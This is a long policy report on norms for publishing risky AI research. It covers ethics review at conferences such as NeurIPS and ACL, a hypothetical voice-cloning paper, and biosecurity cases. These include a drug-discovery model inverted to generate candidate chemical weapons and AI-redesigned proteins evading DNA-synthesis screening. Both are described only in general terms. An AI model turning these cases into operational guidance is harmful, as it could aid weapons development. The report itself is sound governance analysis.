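A small improvement can do great damage if it makes a known harmful technology cheap or reliable enough for wide use. The Partnership accepts this in a footnote and leaves such cases to the separate risk review, since it sees little value in making authors repeat well-known harms. The rule therefore governs only how much authors write, and a short statement is not evidence that a paper is safe. A conference that used the rule to decide which papers to examine for risk would miss the gradual accumulation of small advances that Ovadya and Whittlestone described.

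The Partnership also strongly cautions against judging a paper's risk solely by the dangers its authors list. If a frank list could get a paper rejected, authors would list fewer dangers, and the most honest would be penalized most. The list may also be incomplete, since authors know their method better than they know criminals or vulnerable groups.

This only partly protects honest authors. A reviewer may notice a risk because the author described it, and the experts will probably read the description too. The word "solely" allows this. A conference could reduce the problem by having its experts assess the paper before they see the risks the authors listed, though this would give the experts more work.

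### An invented paper on voice cloning

In the following hypothetical case, a university group thinks it can clone a voice from three seconds of speech, where earlier methods needed a minute. The recommendations apply in a different order than in the white paper, because a project starts long before anyone writes it up.

**Early review.** The group's lead professor asks about consequences when the idea first comes up. A criminologist from another department points out that three seconds is about the length of a voicemail greeting, so a fraudster could imitate almost anyone. The group decides to build a detector alongside the cloning method and to add a hidden signal to every recording the method produces.

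**Commendation.** A doctoral student shows that anyone with the code can remove the hidden signal. Her finding delays the project by a month. The professor thanks her at a department meeting and mentions the finding in the paper.

**Discussion.** The group presents its plans at a seminar with a speech therapist and a bank's fraud investigator. The therapist says that some patients who have lost their voices have only a few short recordings left. After hearing this, the group can explain much better why the work is worth doing.

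**Disclosure.** The paper describes its contribution as a large advance and therefore devotes a full page to the consequences. It cites earlier work on the general dangers of cloned voices and concentrates on the change from a minute to three seconds. It reports that training took 40 hours on one graphics processor, which a small criminal group could afford.

**Peer review.** One reviewer finds the discussion of fraud good but notes that it omits harassment, for instance by a former partner, and asks for this to be added. She gives no opinion on whether the conference should publish the method.

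**Risk review.** The conference sends the paper to a speech engineer, a fraud investigator, a lawyer and a representative of patients. They consider the student's finding and the low training cost as well as the authors' list. They recommend publishing the results and the detector immediately, but without the training details. They also recommend giving the code to vetted researchers who work on detection. The authors announce a date six months later for publishing the rest, so that the delay cannot become permanent.

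Two problems could still spoil this outcome, and the first is vetting. Unlike with a software flaw, there is no vendor to notify. The Partnership on AI noted the same difficulty with fake video on the page for its project. Anyone can claim to be working on detection, checking these claims takes effort, and a group may have to reveal that the method exists before it can find the right people to tell.

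The other is timing, because if this group posted a preprint and code before the review, the experts would be assessing a method that anyone could already download. The early review is therefore the most useful of the six steps for such a paper, and the only one that no conference can enforce.

### Tasks without an owner

The Partnership on AI set out further work that it or others might take on. Much of this work would need money, staff or authority that a single author or conference lacks.

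**Risk levels.** Biologists sort laboratory work into biosafety levels, each with its own precautions. The Partnership thought AI research might use a similar system. It named several features that could put a paper in a higher category, including techniques that allow people to do something on a vastly larger scale, research on vulnerable groups, and research that lets a machine impersonate humans. The invented voice paper would meet at least one of these criteria. Papers at a higher level would receive closer scrutiny but would not be banned. Journals that wrote ethical rules for stem-cell research could follow an international society of specialists, but AI researchers had reached no comparable agreement about what was risky.

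**Reviewers.** AI conferences already struggled to find enough reviewers, and the recommendations would give them more work. The Partnership proposed a database of AI researchers, ethicists and other experts whom conferences or laboratories could consult. Academics often count unpaid reviewing as part of their job, but an expert from a small charity may have no employer who will pay for the time. On the project page, the Partnership had suggested that it might run a pool of experts itself under confidentiality agreements, so that companies could ask for advice without informing their competitors.

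The Partnership asked the AI community, rather than any government, to explore creating an **advisory body** modelled on the NSABB, the American board that had advised on the bird flu papers. The US government created the NSABB after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters, and the Partnership hoped that AI would not need a disaster first. It also recognised that an American board cannot speak for researchers elsewhere, and that nobody knew whether the journals would have followed the NSABB's original advice on bird flu, because the board reversed it.

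**Protocols for deployment.** AI research results can become products with few steps in between, so rules for publishing papers cover only part of the problem. Aviation has established safety standards and ways to hold companies to account. The Partnership encouraged AI companies to test common procedures for deployment and share what they learned. It left open what regulation this would require.

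The Partnership also worried about the place of company research in academic publishing. It suggested that authors disclose their funding more explicitly and report any changes their employer made to a paper, but it did not know how anyone would enforce this.

### The Partnership's own doubts

The Partnership applied its advice to itself and listed the harm that the six recommendations might do.

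| Danger | How it could arise | The Partnership's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time | Authors and reviewers spend hours on consequences that they could have spent on research | A database of reviewers could lighten the load |
| Resentment | Reviews are slow, unexplained, or a matter of ticking boxes | Try the recommendations out and revise them |
| False security | People believe that they have found every risk | Keep reviewing as the research develops |
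| Bad incentives | Authors hide risks or understate their contribution; companies discuss minor risks to distract from major ones; a list of misuses gives criminals ideas | Don't rely on the author's list alone; show sensitive passages to reviewers but cut them before publication |
| Less free inquiry | Researchers avoid basic research with no obvious benefit, or reviewers reject harmless work | Publish most research widely and restrict it only in rare cases |
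| Subjective judgement | People and cultures weigh harms differently | Discuss the differences openly, and use international human-rights law as a common reference |

Some of these dangers are more serious than others. Authors have little reason to understate their contribution, since reviewers usually look for novelty and a modest claim can lead to rejection. Lost time is a more practical worry, because a database does not add reviewers or pay them. The reference to human-rights law gives reviewers from different countries a firmer basis for judgment than their own opinions, but it will settle few arguments about a training technique with thousands of possible uses.

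The Partnership had no measurements showing that any of the six recommendations reduces harm. It called them a first step and expected them to change with experience.

### The Montreal consultation

A year before the white paper, on 13 and 20 May 2020, the Partnership and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group, held two workshops on the same subject. The institute's staff combined the participants' ideas with their own analysis in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020).

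Several of its proposals resemble the Partnership's, including statements on social impact at every conference and tougher requirements for riskier papers. Others go further. Before starting a project, researchers would publish the results and social effects they expect, as many psychologists now register their hypotheses in advance. Some dual-use research might need special authorisation.

The institute also outlined a way to score a paper's risk. A conference would list possible harms and weight each by severity. Each reviewer would score the likelihood of every harm from 0 to 5, multiply each score by the harm's weight, and add up the results. If the reviewers' average total exceeded a set limit, the conference could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or impose stricter conditions.

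Suppose fraud has a weight of 5 and harassment a weight of 3. One reviewer of the voice paper rates their likelihoods at 4 and 3, for a weighted total of 29. Another rates them at 2 and 1, for a total of 13. The average is 21, just over a limit of 20. If the second reviewer had rated the likelihood of fraud at 1, the average would have been 18.5 and the paper would have passed. The method makes reviewers state their assumptions, but it turns a large disagreement into a single figure that looks more exact than it is. The experts on the Partnership's panel would at least have to discuss why they disagreed.

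The institute listed seven possible drawbacks. One was a "black market" for research, where rejected work circulates without criticism. The institute thought this was unlikely to be a large problem, because researchers in universities and companies need recognised publications for their careers. That argument is weaker for code and models, because releasing them can build a researcher's reputation without a journal publication.

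Its final warning was that concerns about harm could be used to justify suppressing research. A publisher with ties to a model's investors could suppress a paper that reveals a danger in the model, and avoid the charge of censorship by calling this a responsible release strategy. Reviewers might also exaggerate the harms of work by researchers from marginalised groups to prevent its publication.

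The Partnership on AI described a similar case, in which a company adopts a restrictive release policy to protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". It admitted in the white paper that outsiders have difficulty telling a real safety concern from a commercial one. Brundage and colleagues had raised the same fear in 2018.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed two remedies: a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each decision, and an appeal to a second committee. The list would help expose bias, but it would also direct malicious readers to the work that experts consider most dangerous, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard. A conference could avoid much of this risk by publishing only numbers and general categories. Neither remedy helps when a company stops a paper before submission, because no outsider knows there is anything to appeal.

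### What researchers thought of review before publication

Workshops attract people who already care about a subject, so a survey of the field is a better guide to its opinion. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The team contacted 3,030 researchers between 16 September and 13 October 2019, before the white paper and during the argument over GPT-2. Of these, 524 (17 percent) completed at least part of the survey.

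The survey defined pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication when work has "some chance of adverse impacts". The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to change a real decision, such as whether to leave out part of the research. Respondents then said how far they agreed that companies, governments and universities doing machine-learning research should practise such review, taking into account the time it would require from researchers.

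| Answer | Share of 373 respondents |
|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 20% |
| Somewhat agree | 39% |
| Somewhat disagree | 19% |
| Strongly disagree | 14% |
| Don't know | 6% |

Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed, though two-thirds of them agreed only somewhat, and a third of all respondents disagreed. The question offered no neutral answer, so some people without a firm opinion may have chosen a mild one. Support was higher among those who knew more about AI safety research or wanted the field to give it a higher priority.

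The respondents had approved of an hour-long conversation that includes the authors. Their approval is good evidence of support for the Partnership's early review, although the timing differs. It is little evidence of whether they would support the sixth recommendation, under which strangers could decide to hold back a paper.

Although respondents mostly favoured openness, most did not think that researchers must always share the trained model. Of those who answered about the model, 22 percent said that sharing it was compulsory, compared with 84 percent for a general description of the methods. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between universities and industry on this question.

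Respondents had fewer citations on average than non-respondents, and more of them were doctoral students or worked in universities. The sample probably under-represented people who build products and rarely publish at these conferences, although their employers make many of the most important release decisions.

Another part of the survey helps explain why researchers might prefer the Partnership's advice to a ministry's. Asked how much they trusted various organizations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), researchers gave the Partnership an average of 1.89. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. The American and Chinese governments scored relatively low, though they govern the two largest AI industries and the Partnership has no authority over the field.

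### What happened to the recommendations

The Partnership continued this work mainly with conferences. In February 2022 it held a workshop for conference organisers and ethics experts with CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British one. The workshop led to *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), which the three organisations published as a set of options for organisers to choose from.

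Participants had five main ideas. Conferences could combine checklists, which remind authors of common problems, with open-ended statements that make them think about less familiar ones. They could train authors and reviewers through exercises rather than lectures. They could invite people whom AI systems affect and pay for their travel. They could give prizes for work that is both technically and ethically good, which would extend to conferences the Partnership's advice that team leaders commend researchers. And they could slow research down a little by accepting papers throughout the year or letting authors revise and resubmit.

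These ideas address some of the weak points of 2021, especially the shortage of people able to judge consequences. They would also cost money, which the participants expected sponsors and funding bodies to provide. The five ideas did not include a separate panel to judge risk. By then NeurIPS had tried both impact statements and a form of ethics review, so organisers had some practical experience to discuss.

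It is harder to trace what member companies did. The Partnership on AI noted in 2021 that some of them already reviewed research internally but rarely published the details. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether a company changed its process because of the white paper or would have done so anyway. In 2023, the Partnership returned to the missing protocols for deployment and published guidance for companies that develop and release large models.

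## Impact statements and ethics review at conferences and universities

In its call for papers for 2020, a year before the Partnership on AI published its white paper, the NeurIPS conference required every submission to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, both good and bad. *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, a forum post from the time, quotes the organisers' warning that they might reject a submission on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality.

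According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), reviewers had to check whether the statement was adequate, but a weak statement alone was not grounds for rejection. Any reviewer could separately flag a submission for ethical concerns, such as an undue risk of harm or the improper use of data. Flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in fields such as AI policy and fairness.

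Thirteen papers reached the pool. The program chairs, who select the papers, rejected four of them on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions, such as rewriting the impact section or removing a problematic dataset. NeurIPS had received 9,467 submissions that year, so it rejected about one in 2,400 for ethical reasons.

In *The Ethics Board* (2021), a blogger who had once proposed a similar board for theoretical computer science wrote that outsiders could not tell what criteria the chairs had used. A committee might reject a paper because its authors had broken professional rules, but it might also do so because it disliked the results. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute had warned about the same thing a few months earlier.

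### What authors wrote in 2020

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 impact statements and sorted the contents by theme. They looked at whether authors described good or bad consequences, how specific and certain the authors were, and what remedies they proposed. The areas of impact included privacy, labor and the environment, but also efficiency and robustness, which are ordinary technical goals that an author could write about without thinking much about society.

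*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) then analysed all 1,898 final statements and published them as a dataset. It recorded where the authors worked and for what kind of institution, so that others could compare responses to the requirement between universities and companies, or across countries and subject areas.

Both studies can show what authors were willing to publish, but not when they first thought about a harm. An author who changed a project because of a danger could have written a statement very similar to that of an author who added a paragraph on the night of the deadline.

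### Why a checklist replaced the statement

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The new checklist covered reproducibility and research ethics as well as social impact. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "n/a" to questions such as whether they had described the limitations of their work, and could add a short justification. They could answer "no" to some questions without risking rejection.

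The program chairs put the checklist in the paper template, hoping that authors would see the questions early. They also told reviewers to reward authors who were open about possible harms. The Partnership gave similar advice, but its white paper came out six weeks after the chairs' announcement, so NeurIPS cannot have taken the idea from the published recommendations.

From 2021 authors had less incentive to write at length about consequences, because the discussion counted towards the page limit. The 2020 impact statement had not. Authors could now discuss harms anywhere in the paper. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space for social impact, but authors could also use it for other material, such as another experiment.

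### Ethics review on a larger scale

In 2021 the conference also began sending every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, even those with poor technical reviews, so the 2020 figure in the table is not comparable with the later ones. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) explained that the aim was to educate authors, including those whose papers the conference would reject.

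| Year | Submissions | Papers for ethics review | Ethics reviewers | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 | 22 | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 105 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 500 | 128 | Rejection or conditions recommended for 4 dataset papers |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 396 | No figure given |

The figures for 2021 leave out a new track for datasets, where the conference rejected one more paper partly for ethical reasons. The figure of 500 papers for 2022 comes from *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, by that year's ethics chairs, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022). The next year's chairs put the number at 474.

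Whether a paper received an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. At NeurIPS 2021, only eight papers were flagged by more than one reviewer. The conference also ran an experiment that year in which two independent committees each reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the committees did better than chance, but a paper flagged by one had only about a one-in-seven chance of being flagged by the other.

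The experts also disagreed on about 26 percent of the papers that had two ethics reviews, as calculated from the percentages that Bengio and colleagues report. Both experts saw no ethical issue in about 35 percent, and neither cleared the remaining 39 percent. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them or found the results badly presented.

Missed papers are harder to count. Late in the 2021 process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers on generating faces and voices that nobody had flagged. The hypothetical voice-cloning paper would have been one of these. They also found papers that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. A similar search in 2022 again found papers with clear problems, while 103 flagged papers in the main track had no apparent problem.

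The flag rate at NeurIPS fell from 4.37 percent in 2022 to 3.77 percent in 2023 (NeurIPS, 2023), which the ethics chairs read as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That is possible, but the conference also changed its review form in 2023 to require main-track reviewers to name a specific concern, and this may have led them to flag fewer papers. Flag rates also vary widely between conferences. In 2021, the natural-language conference NAACL sent 8 percent of its main-track submissions to its ethics committee, nearly three times the NeurIPS rate that year.

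### The NeurIPS rules in 2026

NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023 (*2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines*, 2024), and its rules are still based on that code and its paper checklist. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to consider possible harms and to communicate known or expected consequences. It does not require a section on broader impacts, and did not in 2025 either. Papers without the checklist are desk-rejected, meaning that the organisers turn them away without a full review.

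Ordinary reviewers still flag papers and can choose from eight areas of concern, including safety and security, deception, and surveillance. Ethics reviewers then comment and suggest remedies, but they cannot reject a paper. NeurIPS (2026) describes the process in its call for volunteers as neither disciplinary nor punitive. The program chairs can reject a paper for gross violations of the code, but in past cases they gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

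A reviewer who sees a clear problem does not need to involve an ethics reviewer. The handbook's example is a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. The area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, can then ask for a revision or recommend rejection. This is stricter than the checklist suggests, because an author may answer "no" to a question but can still have the paper rejected for ignoring an obvious misuse.

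For violations of the code, NeurIPS can also withdraw a paper after publication, share the authors' names with other conferences, inform their employers and impose sanctions at future meetings.

Two of the code's provisions deal directly with release and disclosure:

- Authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards that allow controlled use. The code's example is making users accept a code of conduct before they get access.
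- Authors who expose a security flaw in a system should follow the owner's procedures for responsible disclosure.

The first provision is a mild form of structured access, though a code of conduct does little to restrain someone who already has the weights. The second adopts coordinated disclosure from computer security. In 2021, ethics reviewers had found papers describing attacks on publicly deployed systems whose operators had not been adequately informed before publication.

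The code doesn't specify when an author should delay a paper or leave out a method. It requires enough information for others to reproduce the results, but a description of the software and computing resources can be enough, so an author may keep the weights private. These rules offer little help to an author who believes the method itself is dangerous. Under the separate risk review that the Partnership proposed, reviewers would at least have looked for a way to publish such a paper safely.

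The code has stricter rules about the purpose of research. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons systems more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. The weapons rule probably has wide support, since 58 percent of the researchers Zhang and colleagues asked about lethal autonomous weapons strongly opposed other researchers working on them.

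NeurIPS also requires accepted papers to disclose funding and competing interests from the previous three years. The Partnership had not known who could enforce such disclosure, but a conference can, because it controls the final version of the paper.

### ICML, ICLR and the ACL conferences

Other conferences adopted similar measures. In its 2024 guidelines, ICML asked authors whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society, such as disinformation, and told reviewers to take the guidelines into account. In 2021, Bengio and colleagues listed ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, among those that had introduced ethical expectations.

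The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which cover language technology, share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review. ACL Rolling Review based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one, and also expects authors to discuss limitations and social impacts in the paper itself. Its guidance and the 2021 NeurIPS guidance both mention gated release, where people must meet conditions before they receive a model, as one way to reduce harm, but neither requires it.

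ACL handles ethics flags differently from NeurIPS. Reviewers must justify each flag, and ethics chairs make an initial assessment before assigning a full review. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* warns that too many flags burden reviewers and can hold up valuable research. Requiring justifications might have spared NeurIPS some of its trouble in 2022, when reviewers flagged more than 112 main-track papers without explanation.

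ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* announced that authors' answers on the ACL checklist would also be published with every accepted paper, first at the 2025 EMNLP conference and then at other ACL conferences. Misleading answers can lead to desk rejection.

### Box-ticking, expertise and late review

A common complaint about checklists is that authors tick boxes without thinking. Publishing the answers makes this riskier for authors, because readers who know the subject can compare the answers with the paper. But it can also discourage authors from admitting problems frankly. The NeurIPS chairs tried to protect such admissions by asking reviewers to reward honesty.

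In 2024, NeurIPS tried another remedy, an assistant built on a large language model that checked authors' checklist answers before submission. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports that it usually gave four to six specific points of feedback on each of 15 questions. In a survey afterwards, 35 respondents described specific changes to their submissions. Of 52 who commented on problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 said the assistant was too strict. The experiment could not show that the assistant caused the changes, and people who follow its advice may only get better at filling in the form.

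Another objection is that reviewers lack the expertise to judge social harm. Recruiting specialists partly addresses this, but in 2021 their expertise did not match the concerns in the flagged papers. Of the 105 ethics reviewers, 92 knew about discrimination and bias, a concern in 34 flagged papers, while only 34 knew about privacy and security, a concern in 51. The specialists also found it hard to judge a paper without reading all of it, which they had little time to do.

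Growth in submissions adds to the difficulty. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions to the main program, more than twice as many as in 2020. If reviewers flagged these at the 2023 main-track rate of 3.2 percent, about 690 papers would need ethics review. With two reviews per paper and five papers per reviewer, the conference would need at least 276 ethics reviewers. This is feasible, since it found 396 volunteers in 2023, but finding the right specialists for each paper is harder than recruiting enough reviewers.

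Reviewers from different countries work under different laws and standards. Luccioni and colleagues decided not to require approval from an institutional review board for data about people, because many researchers lack access to one.

The most serious weakness for decisions about publication is the timing problem seen with the invented voice paper. NeurIPS lets authors post preprints before and during review, and in 2026 the main ethics review did not begin until 6 July. The conference also lets authors make rejected papers public on its reviewing site, and the handbook lists no exception for papers the chairs reject on ethical grounds.

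Supporters can reply that the review is meant to educate, so it may still influence an author's next project. That is a reasonable defence of the review as education, but it does not make the review a safeguard against a dangerous release. A conference that wanted such a safeguard would have to ask authors not to post certain kinds of papers until the review was over. Authors would then lose the early date that establishes who found a result first, and some would probably submit elsewhere.

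### Stanford ties review to grants

A university can review research earlier than a conference can. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review makes grant money depend on a review at the start of a project. The Partnership recommended a similar early review to research leaders, but researchers who want the grant cannot skip Stanford's. Preprints also don't undermine this review, because it happens before there is a paper to post.

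According to Luccioni and colleagues, Stanford, Microsoft and DeepMind started their own ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as one reason. If so, the conference influenced how institutions approve projects, an effect that does not show up in its rejection figures.

Like any funder's condition, the Stanford review does not cover work that companies pay for themselves. Its reviewers also have less information than conference reviewers, because a proposal describes what a team hopes to find. If a method turns out far more powerful than planned, as might have happened in the hypothetical voice-cloning project, the work would need another review before publication.

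### Changed text and changed behaviour

Most of the measurable changes at conferences are changes to papers. Ethics reviewers in 2021 often recommended only a fuller discussion of harms or limitations. Authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews (31 percent), and some made improvements that Bengio and colleagues considered significant. All eight papers with ethical conditions were eventually accepted, which suggests that a conference can get authors to act when publication depends on it.

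Some requests went beyond wording and concerned the research itself or what others could do with it. In 2020 the conference made some authors remove problematic datasets. In 2021 ethics reviewers recommended new experiments, different data or restrictions on who could receive data and code, but the chairs did not report how many authors restricted their code. The one paper the chairs rejected that year needed changes too large to finish before the deadline for final versions.

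The counts leave out projects that researchers abandoned or models they kept private because of a checklist, since those decisions leave no submission to examine. But we shouldn't be optimistic about the effect of checklists, because researchers kept using withdrawn datasets even after the creators had publicly asked people to stop, which is a much clearer instruction than a general request to consider harm.

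NeurIPS is better placed than most organisations to test whether ethics advice changes authors' behaviour, because it already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing. In a 2026 trial, for example, reviewers may use a language model for some papers but not for others. NeurIPS could randomly choose which papers with minor ethical concerns receive advice, then check a year later which authors had released their code and models, and with what safeguards.

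## Publishing AI research with biological and chemical risks

AI research in biology and chemistry sometimes comes closer to helping someone kill thousands of people than the papers ethics reviewers usually see at machine-learning conferences. Scientists use models to predict how a molecule will act in the body, to design proteins and to generate stretches of DNA, and some of these abilities could help people make weapons as well as drugs. Governments have also watched biology for longer than AI. The US government began writing rules for dual-use biology after the bird flu dispute, years before OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Those rules had little influence on three prominent decisions about publishing AI work of this kind, which the researchers made largely on their own.

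### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses machine learning to search for medicines. In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited the company to speak at a conference about the misuse of new technology. The company's scientists had never considered the question. As an exercise, they took a model that normally avoids toxic molecules and used it to find them. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons.

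Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins reported the exercise in March 2022 in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They had made none of the substances, and they described the result in general terms without publishing the molecules. Urbina and Ekins worked for the company. Much of their outside advice came from their co-authors Lentzos, who studied biological threats at King's College London, and Invernizzi, who worked at Spiez.

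Withholding the molecules was easy to justify, because readers can understand the warning without them. Publishing the warning was harder to justify, because it told everyone that this kind of misuse was possible, which Bostrom would call an idea hazard. But a competent chemist could have had the same idea, and anyone who had it would still need the materials, equipment and skill to make a weapon. The marginal risk was therefore probably small, and many companies with similar models had given misuse as little thought as this one had.

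The four authors weighed all this themselves. Advisers who become co-authors gain from publication, so they cannot replace the separate risk panel that the Partnership on AI had proposed a year earlier. The four recommended that the rest of the field offer such models through a hosted service and share code and data on request.

### Microsoft's two years of silence

Companies that make DNA to order screen requests so that nobody can simply buy the genetic code of a dangerous protein. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity found a gap in this screening. In computer tests, AI design tools could rework a dangerous protein so that the screening software no longer recognised it.

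According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team then followed the approach that computer security uses for a previously unknown flaw. The team told a small group at the workshop and worked in confidence for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, who tested the weakness and built fixes. It gave no public account until the fixes were in wide use. The paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

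Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI research would often allow this kind of disclosure, because most misuse of AI cannot be fixed with a patch. In this case a patch existed, and Microsoft could distribute it through a fairly small number of suppliers. The long delay before disclosure was therefore more useful than the nine months OpenAI took to release the full GPT-2 model, during which nobody had a comparable patch to install.

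But publishing a full account of how the team tested the software could still have done harm, because it would also have shown readers how to get past it, including at any supplier that had not installed the repairs. Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Some wanted everything published so that others could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. The team decided to publish the paper and sort the data and code behind it into tiers by how much harm each item could do. The lowest tier holds low-risk summaries, the next holds sensitive technical data, and the highest holds the critical software.

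The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds the restricted material. A request goes through these steps:

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS with their name, their employer and what they want the material for.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the person is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
3. The researcher signs an agreement for that material, which includes a promise not to disclose it.
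4. IBBIS hands over the data or code.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. The arrangement allows material to be declassified once the risk falls, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

IBBIS is only partly independent. Tessa Alexanian, the paper's second author, is its technical lead, according to a Microsoft podcast. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, and a committee makes the decisions rather than one employee. Even so, a scientist who suspects that the repairs don't work has to request the evidence from an organisation that helped write the paper and received money from Microsoft. Microsoft describes no way to appeal the committee's refusals. The Stanford report on foundation models had suggested a neutral board for a similar problem, and allowing appeals to one would be an easy improvement.

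*Science* agreed to publish on these terms. Microsoft credits two of the journal's editors and its editor-in-chief, and believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. The plan to redact Fouchier's bird flu paper, in the same journal, had failed because there was no distribution system. Microsoft's team brought one that was already built and paid for, so the editors only had to decide whether it was good enough.

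That also limits how many others can follow the example, because few university groups can fund a permanent custodian for one paper. If journals want tiered access to become normal, somebody will have to pay for a shared custodian.

### Evo 2 and the viruses its developers left out

In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a model that reads and generates DNA sequences. The institute built it with the chip company Nvidia and researchers at several universities. Evo 2 works somewhat like a language model, but it was trained on the genomes of bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms instead of web pages. Researchers can use it, for instance, to estimate whether a mutation in a gene linked to breast cancer is likely to be harmful.

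The developers published the weights, the code and the training data. But before training, they removed the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, because they did not want the model to help anyone design or alter such viruses. A professor of medicine at Stanford and her laboratory advised them on responsible development.

Unlike in the other two cases, the developers made their main safety decision before the model existed, when it took little effort, and had nothing to withhold afterwards. Filtering also suits an open-weight model better than an acceptable-use rule, which the developer could not enforce.

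Later tests by other researchers found that leaving out the data gives only partial protection, and that people who have the weights can undo some of that protection. If the Arc Institute had offered a hosted service instead of releasing the weights, it could have watched for such attempts and closed the accounts involved. But it would have had to decide who should get an account, and many laboratories could not have adapted the model to their own work.

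### American oversight from 2024 to late 2026

The US government's rules are about experiments, and it has never had a special rule for publishing biological AI models. In May 2024, it issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, which merged its older rules on dual-use research of concern with those on pathogens that scientists might make more capable of causing a pandemic. The policy covered computational models under "Voluntary Guidance", so a university could review a risky model as it would a risky experiment, but it didn't have to.

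Even the policy's binding parts were barely used. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to revise or replace it within 120 days.

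The White House's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), mainly addressed dangerous gain-of-function research, which changes a biological agent in ways that make it more dangerous. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), announced an end to federal funding for such research in countries like China and Iran and in places with too little oversight. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy. In its *Implementation Update*, it also stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and told grant holders to look for such work in their current projects.

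The 120 days ran out in early September 2025. Later that month Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, noted that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It replaces the 2024 policy and earlier ones from 2012, 2014 and 2017.

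The new policy forbids federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project would only potentially lead to such research, an agency can fund it after a single independent body has examined the proposal. "Potentially" means that experts would consider the outcome more than trivially likely. The old policies relied largely on lists of agents, while the new one requires a judgement of risk in each case. This covers unlisted dangers but makes it harder to tell which projects are restricted. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will confuse scientists about what the government will support.

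The White House's high-risk life sciences policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including building models and software or using them to design new biological agents, unless a country or institution of concern is involved. The policy applies once someone proposes to make or modify a dangerous agent that resulted from such research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose to monitor AI in biology rather than withhold funding from it. A group of federal agencies will follow developments, but the policy gives it no power over releases.

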